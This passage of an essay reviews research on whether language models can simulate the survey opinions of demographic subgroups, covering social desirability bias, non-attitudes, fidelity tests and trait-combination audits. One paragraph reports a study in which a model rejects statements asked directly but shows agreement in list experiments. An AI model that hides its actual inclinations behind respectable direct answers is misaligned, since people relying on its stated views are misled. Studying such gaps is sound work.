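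The same algebra applies to opinions, with people in place of comments, the views they hold in place of the true labels, and the views they write in place of the models' labels. If we knew that at most 20% of supporters in the mining town hide their view and at most 5% of opponents claim to be supporters, a reported share of 30% would mean that true support is between 26% and 38%. Without such limits, true support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

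The analogy is weaker for simulated respondents. A classifier labels a real comment, but a simulated miner has no held view, and her answers relate to real miners only through the training data. Prompting her again gives no information about how candid those miners were when they wrote. Calibration is also harder, because experts can judge which comments in a sample are toxic but cannot directly observe what people privately believe.

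### Whether there is a held view to recover

All this assumes that each person has a definite view and either reports or hides it. Blair and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that it fails for people who answer without having a specific attitude.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that people often state opinions they don't hold. When pollsters interviewed the same Americans several times, many changed their answers in ways that looked almost random, and he concluded that they had no real opinion on the issue. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later proposed that most people have a mix of considerations for and against a policy, and answer based on whichever come to mind. On this view, the wording of a question or a story in that morning's news can change people's answers without anyone lying.

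*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) cites other research that attributes part of the instability to measurement error, in which vague questions produce inconsistent answers from people with stable opinions. In the surveys the paper used, people with weaker party loyalties were no less consistent when asked again, although one might expect them to have more non-attitudes.

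Non-attitudes can produce the same distribution of answers as firm views. Suppose 70% of residents in each of two towns say they support a policy. In one town, 70% are firm supporters and 30% are firm opponents. In the other, everyone is ambivalent and says yes with a probability of 70% each time they are asked. In a second interview, everyone in the first town would repeat their answer, compared with 58% in the second.

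A distribution of survey answers therefore exists even where settled opinions don't, and researchers could still try to reproduce it with a model. But the ambivalent town has no true level of support for people to conceal. If its residents' posts show 85% support and a survey shows 70%, this is probably because writing a post brings different considerations to mind than answering a questionnaire. The sceptic then can't claim that text hides people's true values, but can still claim that it doesn't determine how they would answer a survey. This weaker claim is just as serious for anyone who wants to replace the survey.

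The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. A miner probably has a settled view about whether her mine should close, but she may never have thought about financial regulation.

Language models seem to miss how loosely people's opinions on different issues are connected. Bang and colleagues gave models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real ones. One possible cause is that politically engaged people, whose opinions are more consistent, write more of the political text that models learn from.

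Adding randomness isn't a good remedy, because people's opinions are far from random, even though they are less orderly than a party line. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, standard ways of making the simulated answers more varied reduced their consistency between two askings to 33–59% of the level real people showed over ten days.

### Surveys record stated views too

Surveys have the same weakness as text, because they also record what people say, which may differ from what they believe. When researchers score a model against a survey, they compare it with what people told a pollster. If people misstate their views in the same way online and in surveys, a model can match the survey and share its error.

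Suppose 50% of people support an authoritarian government but a survey reports 64%, a gap of 14 points, which is about the average that Blair and colleagues found. If models are scored against the survey, one that predicts 64% gets a perfect score, and one that predicts the true figure is marked 14 points wrong. If people are more candid on anonymous forums than with interviewers, a model that learned from those forums could score worse because its estimates are closer to people's actual views.

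How much the gap matters depends on the purpose. A firm that wants to predict a poll result needs stated views, so a model's match with past polls is direct evidence of its usefulness. Predicting how people would vote in a secret ballot, or whether they would protest, requires their held views. Agreement with a survey is then good evidence only to the extent that respondents answered candidly, and candour may differ between subgroups.

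### Models that give respectable answers

A model can also favour socially acceptable answers because developers train it to avoid giving offence. This bias would add to any distortion from people who misrepresented their views in the text it learned from.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models 50 invented characters with known personality traits. Each model completed a personality questionnaire as each character, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted the results substantially. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between pairs of equally flattering statements, and the characters' intended traits still came through fairly well. The experiment shows that question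 format can limit this distortion, but it does not show how much models distort their answers without being told to.

*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used list experiments to study three models' own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected statements such as "torture can sometimes be justified" when asked yes or no, but when asked how many statements on a list it agreed with, it gave higher counts if the list included one of them. Adding an obviously false statement about the sun didn't raise the counts. The difference can't be read as a share of people because a single model isn't a population, but it shows that a direct question may not reveal everything a model is inclined to say.

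*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* comes closest to testing the gap between stated and held views in simulated groups. It compared three models' simulations of 5,441 respondents with answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. On nine questions with a socially desirable answer, all three models leaned towards that answer more than people did. The average shift was between 0.12 and 0.22, where 1 would be a move from one end of the answer scale to the other. People may also have given more socially desirable answers than their real views, so the models could be further from held views than these figures suggest.

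The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on every question, so the models may simply have leaned left. Questions on drug addiction and gender roles are better tests because left and right differed only weakly on them. GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the desirable answer on drug addiction but away from it on gender roles.

Asking in more neutral language what "this respondent" would think reduced the average distance from the human answers from 0.31 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GPT-4.1-mini. The improvement for GPT-4.1-mini could be due to the choice of questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance grew from 0.18 to 0.22. Asking for sincere answers, a standard technique with people, made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate.

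Better wording removed some of the error, so that part was an elicitation failure. Most of the error remained, and because all three models had been post-trained, the experiment can't show how much of the remainder came from the training text.

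## Comparisons of simulated answers with real surveys

The strongest argument that models can recover a group's opinions from text is that some simulated answers closely match real surveys. If text were as misleading as theory allows in the worst cases, such matches would occur only by luck.

### The case from demonstrated fidelity

The argument began when Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, simulated thousands of respondents to American surveys. This is the work, published in a journal in 2023, that introduced the idea of algorithmic fidelity. A model trained on text by many kinds of people has many biases rather than one, they argued, and a description of a person selects among them. They proposed that a model should meet four criteria before social scientists use it in place of people:

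- readers can't tell its answers from human ones;
- readers can infer from an answer the main facts about the person in the prompt;
- the answer follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content;
- ideas, demographics and behaviour are related in its answers as they are in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

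Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. An earlier survey had asked Americans for four words describing each party's supporters, and GPT-3 wrote lists as a simulated counterpart of each respondent. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing their source. The judges attributed 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing.

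In another study, GPT-3 predicted how respondents to the American National Election Studies had voted. The prompt gave up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance.

| Election | Republican share, real respondents | Republican share, simulated | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
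| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have included the 2020 results.

The percentage of matching votes also limits the error in a group's total. Each mismatch moves the total by one person, so if 97% of a group's votes match, the simulated and real totals differ by at most 3 percentage points. In the three elections, 94% to 97% of Black respondents' votes and 97% of strong partisans' votes matched, so GPT-3 had the split between the two parties nearly right in these groups.

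Stating someone's party in the prompt largely reveals their vote, though, and accuracy was lower when the prompt revealed less. Simulated votes matched the real votes of only 74% to 82% of weak partisans. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, 53% matched in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find these independents especially hard to predict.

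In the third study, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven questions and predicted their answer to a twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations between answers were on average only 0.026 weaker in the simulated data than in the real data. This supports the fourth criterion, but a researcher simulating a group that nobody has surveyed would not have the eleven real answers used for each prediction.

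Kumagae and Kaneko cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which extends the case to experiments. Predicting an experiment's result is a different task from estimating a group's opinions, because the result is usually a difference, such as the difference in support between people who read a message and people who didn't. If a model overstates support by 15 points in both groups, it still gets the difference right. Success with experiments therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate how many members of a group hold a view.

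### Twenty cells and 84 questions

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) provide much better evidence about cells in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults, and sorted respondents into 20 cells by race (white or non-white), gender (man or woman) and five levels of ideology. For each cell, they compared real answers to 84 policy questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

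The model answered each question 20 times as a member of the cell, and separately estimated what percentage of the cell would choose each option. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of cell and question. Its average error, measured by normalised Wasserstein distance, was about 0.09, and the error of the simulated answers was about 0.11 higher. The 20 simulated answers were often identical, even where real people disagreed. Since the same model did much better when asked for percentages, much of the error in the simulated answers came from how it was asked rather than from a lack of knowledge.

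The direct estimates were about equally accurate for white and non-white people, and for men and women, after Gong and colleagues accounted for the question and for ideology. They were somewhat less accurate for conservatives. A regression using only the question's wording, the cell's traits and the form of the prompt explained about half the variation in error on questions that weren't used to fit it. A pollster could use such a regression to decide which questions still need human respondents.

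These results support the optimists because each cell combines three traits. But the cells are broad, averaging about 3,000 respondents, since Gong and colleagues wanted each to be well represented in the survey. The prompt again included ideology, which predicts many policy views. The accuracy figures for race and gender also average over the other traits, so a poor result for one combination, such as very conservative non-white women, might not show up in them.

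### How errors in cells disappear from the total

Most comparisons report accuracy for a whole population, which says much less about its cells than one might expect. Let s_c be cell c's share of the population and e_c the error in its simulated support, counted as positive when the simulation is too high. The error in the total is

$$e_{\text{total}} = \sum_c s_c\,e_c$$

Positive and negative errors offset each other in this sum. In the following invented example, they do so completely:

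| Group | Share of adults | Real support | Simulated support | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 20% | 30% | 54% | +24 |
| Urban | 80% | 55% | 49% | −6 |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The simulation has the total exactly right, but it puts rural support above urban support when the reverse is true.

The smaller a cell is, the less its error changes the total, so a small cell can be badly wrong while the total looks accurate, even if no other error offsets it. If a cell makes up 1% of the population and its simulated support is 40 points too high, the total rises by only 0.4 points, which no pollster would notice.

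Real simulations show the same pattern. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), an unfinished draft, compares answers from a range of models with those of 17,673 Americans to 30 policy questions from 2021. For three of the newer models, the table gives the median error in the percentage supporting a policy.

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
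|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks tolerable on the whole population, but its typical error for Republicans is five times as large.

Shor and colleagues attribute the errors to partisan stereotypes. The models relied heavily on the party named in the prompt and much less on other traits. Nearly all of them overstated the gap between Democrats and Republicans. If a model makes Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative, the two errors at least partly offset each other in the total.

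### Errors in subgroups

Verasight, an American polling company, has published a series of similar comparisons. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that simulation fails. But its reports describe the prompts and include results that favour simulation.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) gave several OpenAI models descriptions of 1,500 people from a real poll and had the models answer as those people. On approval of Donald Trump, the best model's percentages were off by 4 points on average, and the worst model's by 23. In subgroups by race and age, the best model's average error was 8 points. In a later summary of the same work, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) reported an average subgroup error of 10 points, with errors of up to 30 points in the smallest subgroups. Sampling noise in the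 survey may account for part of the 30-point errors, so the largest errors may not be typical of the model.

It is useful to compare a simulation's error with that of the simplest guess, which is that a subgroup resembles the country. In Morris's poll, 55% of all respondents and 70% of Black respondents disapproved of Trump. The model put Black disapproval at 85%, an error of 15 points, which is the same error as using the national figure. The model had the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. It did better for young people, estimating 76% disapproval when the poll found 68%. That is an error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the national figure.

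Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the best simulation they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, finances and news habits. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimate the probability of each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points overall, but 10.4 among independents, 11.7 among Republicans and 13.8 among Democrats. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger simulated sample repeats the same bias.

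This simulation made the parties too moderate, whereas Shor and colleagues found them too extreme. The way Verasight built its simulated people may explain the difference. Shor and colleagues described real respondents, so each simulated person's party and ideology came from the same real person. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models based on demographics and location. If they also drew these traits separately, their simulated population would contain too many Republicans who had voted for Democrats, and vice versa. That would make both parties look more moderate whatever the language model did. The errors by party are therefore weak evidence about what the language model had learned from text.

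Shor and colleagues report results for rare combinations of traits from one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its mean error for the survey's 121 Black Republicans was 26.9 points, slightly lower than the 29.5 points for all Republicans. But it identified the majority's side on only half of the 30 issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans. They conclude that accuracy falls substantially for less common groups, which the figures support for the majority's side but not for the size of the error. If Black Republicans are closely divided on many issues, even a small error could put the majority on the wrong side. These 121 people are 0.7% of the sample, so a 27-point error among them changes the result for the whole sample by about 0.2 points.

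The same draft gives a reason not to attribute all such error to the training text. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about the same 200 people in 100 different orders. Depending on the order, the share of simulated respondents who would allow abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. The training text was the same each time, so gaps in it can't explain the differences between orders.

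Most of this evidence is American, but Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated the 2,012 people in Singapore who took part in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey. They gave GPT-5.4 fourteen facts about each person, such as ethnicity, religion, job and the language spoken at home, and collected 30 sets of answers per person. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations across 27 questions, a result they call moderately faithful.

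The simulated answers matched the real spread much less closely. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), real Singaporeans gave benefit fraud an average of 2.5. The simulated average was 1.00, which is possible only if practically every simulated person chose 1. The same thing happened with theft, bribery, terrorism and several other questions. Practically all the simulated people also agreed that immigration fills important job vacancies, but real people were divided. The training text is unlikely to be this unanimous, which suggests estimation error, an elicitation failure or both.

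Lam and colleagues identified only one earlier study devoted to simulating public opinion in Singapore. That study, by Tan and others, found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so a simulation could estimate national totals accurately while misrepresenting Malays.

### Whether a person's answers fit together

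Each comparison so far covers one question at a time. The relationships between answers also matter for small subgroups, because a researcher may define a subgroup partly by an opinion, such as women who hold traditional values. Estimating what these women think about work requires knowing how traditional values and views on work are related among women.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They simulated 100 people for each of several hundred cells, defined by up to eight traits. For each real respondent in a cell, they measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar set of answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances and divided it by the same figure for real respondents compared with one another. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people cover the range of real people as well as a second real sample would.

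| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of answers and their correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

For the third row, a computer drew each answer at random according to the cell's real percentages, so a simulated person's answer to one question had no connection with their answer to another. All six language models did worse than these random draws, which had the advantage of using the real percentages. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' percentages to match the real ones, question by question, the models did better than the random draws. The models had therefore learned something about which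 answers go together, but less than a simple statistical model could learn from the cell's own survey responses.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, compared archived Pew surveys with the answers of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. Jev estimated that 61% of Americans think men and women have similar abilities in the workplace, close to the survey's 63%. But its estimates were at least 40 points too low for people who describe themselves as having traditional values. It estimated 20% for women in this group, compared with 62% in the survey, and 16% for men, compared with 56%. Telling Jev that a person had traditional values made its predictions less accurate than giving the person's sex alone.

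Wu and Xiao also checked whether the model's probabilities describe any single population. The share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan can be worked out in two ways, which must agree:

$$P(\text{debt})\,P(\text{loan}\mid\text{debt}) = P(\text{loan})\,P(\text{debt}\mid\text{loan})$$

Wu and Xiao reversed the order of the questions in two cases, one about personal finances and one about race relations, and the simulated population changed in both. As a hypothetical example, a model might put 40% of people in debt and give half of them a car loan, so that 20% of people have both. Asked in the other order, it might give 45% of people a car loan and put 60% of those borrowers in debt, so that 27% have both. The two percentages cannot both be true of the same population.

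A researcher could use this check on a subgroup that nobody has surveyed. If the distributions from two orders differ by a total variation distance D, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the true distribution. Passing the check wouldn't show that the simulation is right, since both distributions could have the same error.

### Published polls as a rival explanation

A simulation may match a survey because the model was trained on that survey's results, or others like them. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The survey they used came out in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training text runs to October 2023. They think it unlikely that the text included results broken down by demographic group, but OpenAI doesn't disclose what the training text contained.

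Simulations have had mixed success on questions without published results. Morris asked about a proposal, made after the model's training text ended, to limit local zoning rules. In the real poll, 28% supported the proposal, 43% opposed it and 29% didn't know. The simulated figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. Even among people with an opinion, real support was 39%, so the simulation was 20 points too high and wrongly showed majority support.

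Morris and Leff ran a larger test. In December 2025 they invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, asked 2,000 American adults those questions, and simulated the same people's answers with GPT-5.2. The average error across 52 questions was 14.5 points per answer option, with averages of 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. The error was 33 points on a question about whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones.

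A few of these questions went very well, however. The average error was 3.8 points on interest in visiting an imaginary theme park called Trump Land, and it's very unlikely that anyone had published a poll on that before. The prompt included each person's 2024 vote, so the model only had to infer that Trump voters would be keener to go, but this still meant applying something learned from text to a question the text probably never covered. Similarly, GPT-3's training data couldn't have included the results of the 2020 election, but the model could simulate the vote using what it had learned about how partisans voted in earlier years.

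Published polls could also explain the accuracy of Verasight's strongest simulation. Its error was 2.1 points for Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points for which party people would support in the next congressional election. Both errors are close to the noise in a real poll of 1,000 people, and pollsters ask both questions constantly. The error was 12.8 points for how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. But people also write most about the questions that are polled frequently, and party predicts the answers to them especially well, so these results can't show which of the three advantages produced the accuracy. A better test would use a survey whose publisher released the results for some subgroups before a model's training and withheld the rest.

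A model can simulate a population poorly even when that population's survey results are public. Anyone could download the World Values Survey responses from Singapore years before GPT-5.4 existed, yet the model's simulated Singaporeans all gave the same answers to questions that divided the real respondents. The model may never have seen the results as readable text, or it may not have used them when answering as a particular person.

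For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model infers a subgroup's opinion or repeats a published figure. If survey reports count as text, a model that repeats the figure has still recovered the opinion from text, as of the survey's date. For subgroups that no published table covers, the model must infer how traits combine, and audits of simulated people suggest that models lose some information about those combinations.

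### What a good match proves

A close match between simulated and real answers can refute the claim that text carries no information about a subgroup. The simulation must come closer to the subgroup's real answers than the national figure does, and the prompt must not reveal the answer, for instance by naming the party of someone whose vote the model is meant to predict. Some results meet these conditions at least in part. Gong and colleagues' model was about as accurate for non-white as for white respondents, and Morris's simulation was closer to young people's views than the national figure was.

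A good match between simulated and surveyed answers doesn't refute the stronger sceptical claim, which is that text doesn't determine a cell's opinions. In the earlier example of two populations with the same text, a model would estimate 70% support in both, although actual support was 70% in the first and 34% in the second. A survey of the first would match the model's estimate exactly. It would also show that people in that cell who don't write resemble those who do on that question, which no one could have learned from the text alone.

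Argyle and colleagues suggest establishing a model's fidelity on a topic and then using the model where there are no human data. This assumes that errors in untested cells resemble errors in tested ones. A pollster could defend that assumption for another broad group of American adults on another much-debated policy. It is harder to defend for the cells where simulation is most attractive, because researchers can only test cells that surveys reach. Kumagae and Kaneko, for example, kept only cells with at least 100 real respondents. People who are offline, can't read or refuse to talk to pollsters are largely missing from both the training text and the surveys, so a model could misrepresent them badly and still pass every comparison with survey respondents.

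## Audits of simulated people with two or three traits

Few audits test simulated people with combined traits, because few surveys reach enough people who share several traits. *SimBench* (2025) collects 20 datasets for testing simulations, but only five have enough participants to compare demographic groups, and it groups those participants by one trait at a time. Such tests can't show whether a model that simulates a Black Republican uses both traits or only one.

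### Tracing which traits a model uses

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested how well language models estimate subgroups' survey answers, using 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. They grouped respondents by age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education, and computed the real distribution of answers in every group with at least 20 respondents. The groups covered 31 single traits, 405 pairs and 1,355 combinations of three. Eight models then estimated how 1,000 people with each profile would answer each question. The models produced about 21 million distributions, including repeat runs and variations on the method.

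A simulated distribution for Black Republicans doesn't reveal which traits the model used, but its error can. For a cell g, the error is

$$e_g = \hat{p}_g - p_g$$

where p̂ is the simulated distribution and p the real one, so e has one number for each answer option. If a model makes one characteristic mistake about Black people and another about Republicans, a simulation that uses both traits should contain both mistakes. Here is an invented example, in percentage points:

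| Error for | Agree | Unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Black Republicans | +1 | +8 | −9 |

The last row looks much more like the error for Republicans than like the sum. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. The last row's similarity is 0.99 to the error for Republicans and 0.59 to the sum, so the model has apparently simulated Black Republicans as if they were simply Republicans.

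For every pair of traits and every question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked whether the pair's error was closer to the sum of the two single-trait errors or to one of those errors alone. With GPT-4o-mini, a single-trait error was closer 78.4% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because there are two single-trait errors that could be closer but only one sum, and random variation decides many close cases. They therefore created artificial pairs with known answers. The pair's error was the sum of the two single-trait errors in one set and the larger of the two in the other, with noise from repeated runs of the model added in both.

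The single trait won 40.3% of contests when the errors truly added up, and 84.3% when the pair had truly lost one trait. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore

$$\frac{78.4-40.3}{84.3-40.3} \approx 0.87$$

of the way from adding traits to dropping one.

### Real cells are close to the sum of their traits

The test makes sense only if the effects of traits on real opinions add up, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran a similar test on the survey itself, replacing errors with each cell's difference from the whole population, s = p − p(population). Among pairs of traits with at least 100 respondents, the sum of the two traits' differences predicted the pair's difference better than the better single trait did in 44.4% of cases. Even a perfectly additive population would have scored only 49.3% with samples of the same size. Among pairs with at least 200 respondents, the figures were 47.8% for the survey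 and 52.5% for a perfectly additive population.

They also fitted the equation

$$s_{AB} \approx \alpha\,s_A + \beta\,s_B$$

to each pair. Perfect addition gives weights of 1 and 1, while dropping a trait gives 1 and 0. The median weights were 0.95 and 0.95.

Cells also differ more from the population as they combine more traits. After correction for sampling noise, the average squared distance between a cell's answers and the population's was 0.0082 for one trait, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. From one trait to three, squared distance grew 2.5-fold and ordinary distance about 1.6-fold. The traits' separate effects add up to account for this growth, with each trait moving the cell a little further from the average. For pairs, the squared distance was slightly below the additive prediction, by 0.0008.

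Additivity is still an approximation. In 15.1% of pairs with at least 100 respondents, the rule predicted a negative share for some answer, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos replaced with zero. Averages over many questions can also hide a strong interaction on a single question, like those Gelman described in presidential voting.

### Simulated cells follow one trait

All eight models gave similar results. The third column repeats the calculation above with each model's own noise, so that 0 means adding traits and 1 means dropping one.

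| Model | Single trait beats the sum (pairs) | Position from 0 to 1 | Full sum wins (three traits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

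With three traits, the full sum would win 67.2% of contests if a model were perfectly additive and 6.6% if it dropped traits. The real models were close to 6.6%. Usually two of the three traits, or one alone, explained the error best. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered questions from only two waves, one about crime and personal worries and one about science.

Changing the format didn't help. The single trait won 75% to 83% of the time when models played one person at a time, or when Rennard and Xypolopoulos read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. Telling GPT-4o-mini to combine both identities, or to reason step by step, left its rate at about 79%. The same instructions made Claude Haiku 4.5 worse, raising its rate from 79.7% to 83.1% and 85.5%. These results make it less likely that the models failed simply because of how they were asked, but a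 model could still hold information that no prompt has drawn out. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looks for such information inside a model, using 169 two-trait cells from Pew's surveys.

An error common to all groups could distort this comparison. Suppose a model overstates agreement by 10 points for everyone but combines traits perfectly. Its error is 10 points for each trait and 10 for the pair, so the error for either trait alone matches the pair's error exactly, while the sum of the two is twice as large. The real models do have common errors of this kind. The error for an unrelated third trait had a median similarity of 0.84 with the pair's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better-matching single trait.

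For a model that adds traits perfectly, the right prediction in an additive population is

$$e_{AB} = e_A + e_B - e_{\text{population}}$$

where the last term is the model's error for the average American. With this correction, the models still scored between 0.80 and 0.95 on the scale from adding to dropping. Another check avoids errors altogether by comparing how far each trait moves the model's own answers. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum won 9.3% of these contests, when a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have won 29.7%. On the same cells, real people scored 44.4% out of a possible 49.3%. I find this comparison the most convincing evidence that the models fail to combine traits, because a shared error can't produce it.

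### Race and religion drop out most often

Models kept the trait that mattered more for the question only slightly more often than random choice would. The trait they kept was the one that moved real opinion further in 53% to 58% of pairs, compared with 50% to 52% for random choice.

Across five models, race survived 9.5 percentage points less often than its effect on real opinion warranted, and religion 5.0 points less often, while gender survived 12.5 points more often. Yet race and religion divide Americans' answers more than the other traits do, and gender divides them very little. With GPT-4o-mini, minority identities (Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish) survived 19 to 23 points less often than warranted, and white identity survived 16 points more often.

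When race is the only trait in the prompt, it changes GPT-4o-mini's answers by an average of 8.0 points, the same as in the survey, though not always in the right direction. The effect weakens when the prompt names a second trait.

Most of this pattern exists before post-training. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, race survived 10.8 points less often than warranted and religion 5.3 points less often. Post-training changed each figure by less than a point. Mistral-7B gave a similar result on two waves. The comparison covers only these two small models and could have missed changes of up to about 6 points for race and 3 for religion. Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that the cause lies in the training text. It could equally lie in how a model learns from that text, so the finding doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

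*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) also found that models misrepresent race and religion most. The study gave 14 models eight of a real respondent's earlier answers and up to 15 demographic facts, then asked them to predict further answers. The models reproduced group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups.

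Wang, Shan and Ku also replaced some respondents' demographic profiles in the prompt with a stranger's. The simulated differences between groups followed the profile in the prompt more than the respondent's own answers. A model can therefore use a demographic label and still draw the wrong inference from it, which is a different error from ignoring the label.

The two papers report conflicting results on whether models exaggerate differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku found that simulated groups were too similar, but GPT-4o-mini, given one trait at a time, produced party and gender effects nearly twice as large as the real ones. The long prompts in *Necessary for What?* may explain the conflict, since they include many other facts that could weaken the effect of each label.

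Which trait matters most also depends on the questions. Using ten items from the American National Election Studies, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* removed traits from the prompt and measured the distance (Jensen–Shannon divergence) between GPT-4.1-mini's answers and people's. The distance was 0.090 with all eight traits, 0.186 without party and ideology, and 0.265 with no traits. Party and ideology contributed more than the other six traits together. On Pew's broader range of topics, party usually mattered more than race and religion but less than age, education and income. In Europe, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that simulations ranked countries correctly on some topics mainly because the prompt named the country, while facts about the individual contributed little.

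### Most of the error is in the single traits

Simulated pairs are inaccurate mostly because the model's estimates for single traits are inaccurate, rather than because models drop a trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used the additive rule to combine the real single-trait distributions from Pew, and the results were on average 6.2 points of total variation distance from the real pairs, compared with 23.8 points for GPT-4o-mini's own simulation. When they applied the same rule to the model's single-trait estimates, the error was 24.7 points, so combining traits better does not help while those estimates are this inaccurate.

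The 6.2-point figure somewhat understates the rule's error, because the same people appear in the pair and in the single-trait figures, so the two share sampling errors. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore took the single-trait figures from one random half of the respondents and the pairs from the other half. The error rose to 10.6 points, but the halves differed by 13.4 points for the same pair. Because that difference includes noise from both halves, a perfect simulator scored against only one of them would show an error of about 13.4/√2 = 9.5 points. If the errors are independent, so that their squares add, this leaves about √(10.6² − 9.5²) ≈ 5 points for real interactions and for noise in the single-trait figures. Interactions are therefore small on average, though not necessarily zero.

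Splitting cells in half also directly measures the noise floor. The table shows the results for cells with at least 40 respondents. A perfect simulator's distance from the full cell would be about half the distance between the two halves, because the simulator has no noise of its own and the full cell has less noise than either half.

| Traits in the profile | Distance between two halves of a cell | Error of a perfect simulator | Error of GPT-4o-mini |
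|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.9 | about 4 | 21.2 |
| Two | 12.0 | about 6 | 23.8 |
| Three | 14.7 | about 7 | 26.9 |

Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that adding traits hardly changes the model's accuracy once noise is taken into account. Subtracting the perfect simulator's error leaves an error of 17 points for one trait and nearly 20 for three, so accuracy may fall slightly. But the perfect simulator's measured error leaves out the smallest and noisiest cells, which are more common with three traits, so the true change is probably smaller.

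Some of the single-trait error comes from how the models answered. GPT-4o-mini put 5.1% of people under "refused", compared with 0.7% in the survey, and leaving out refusals reduced its single-trait error from 21.2 to 16.8 points. Two GPT-4o-mini runs with the same prompt also differed by about 12 points on average, as much as two halves of a real two-trait cell.

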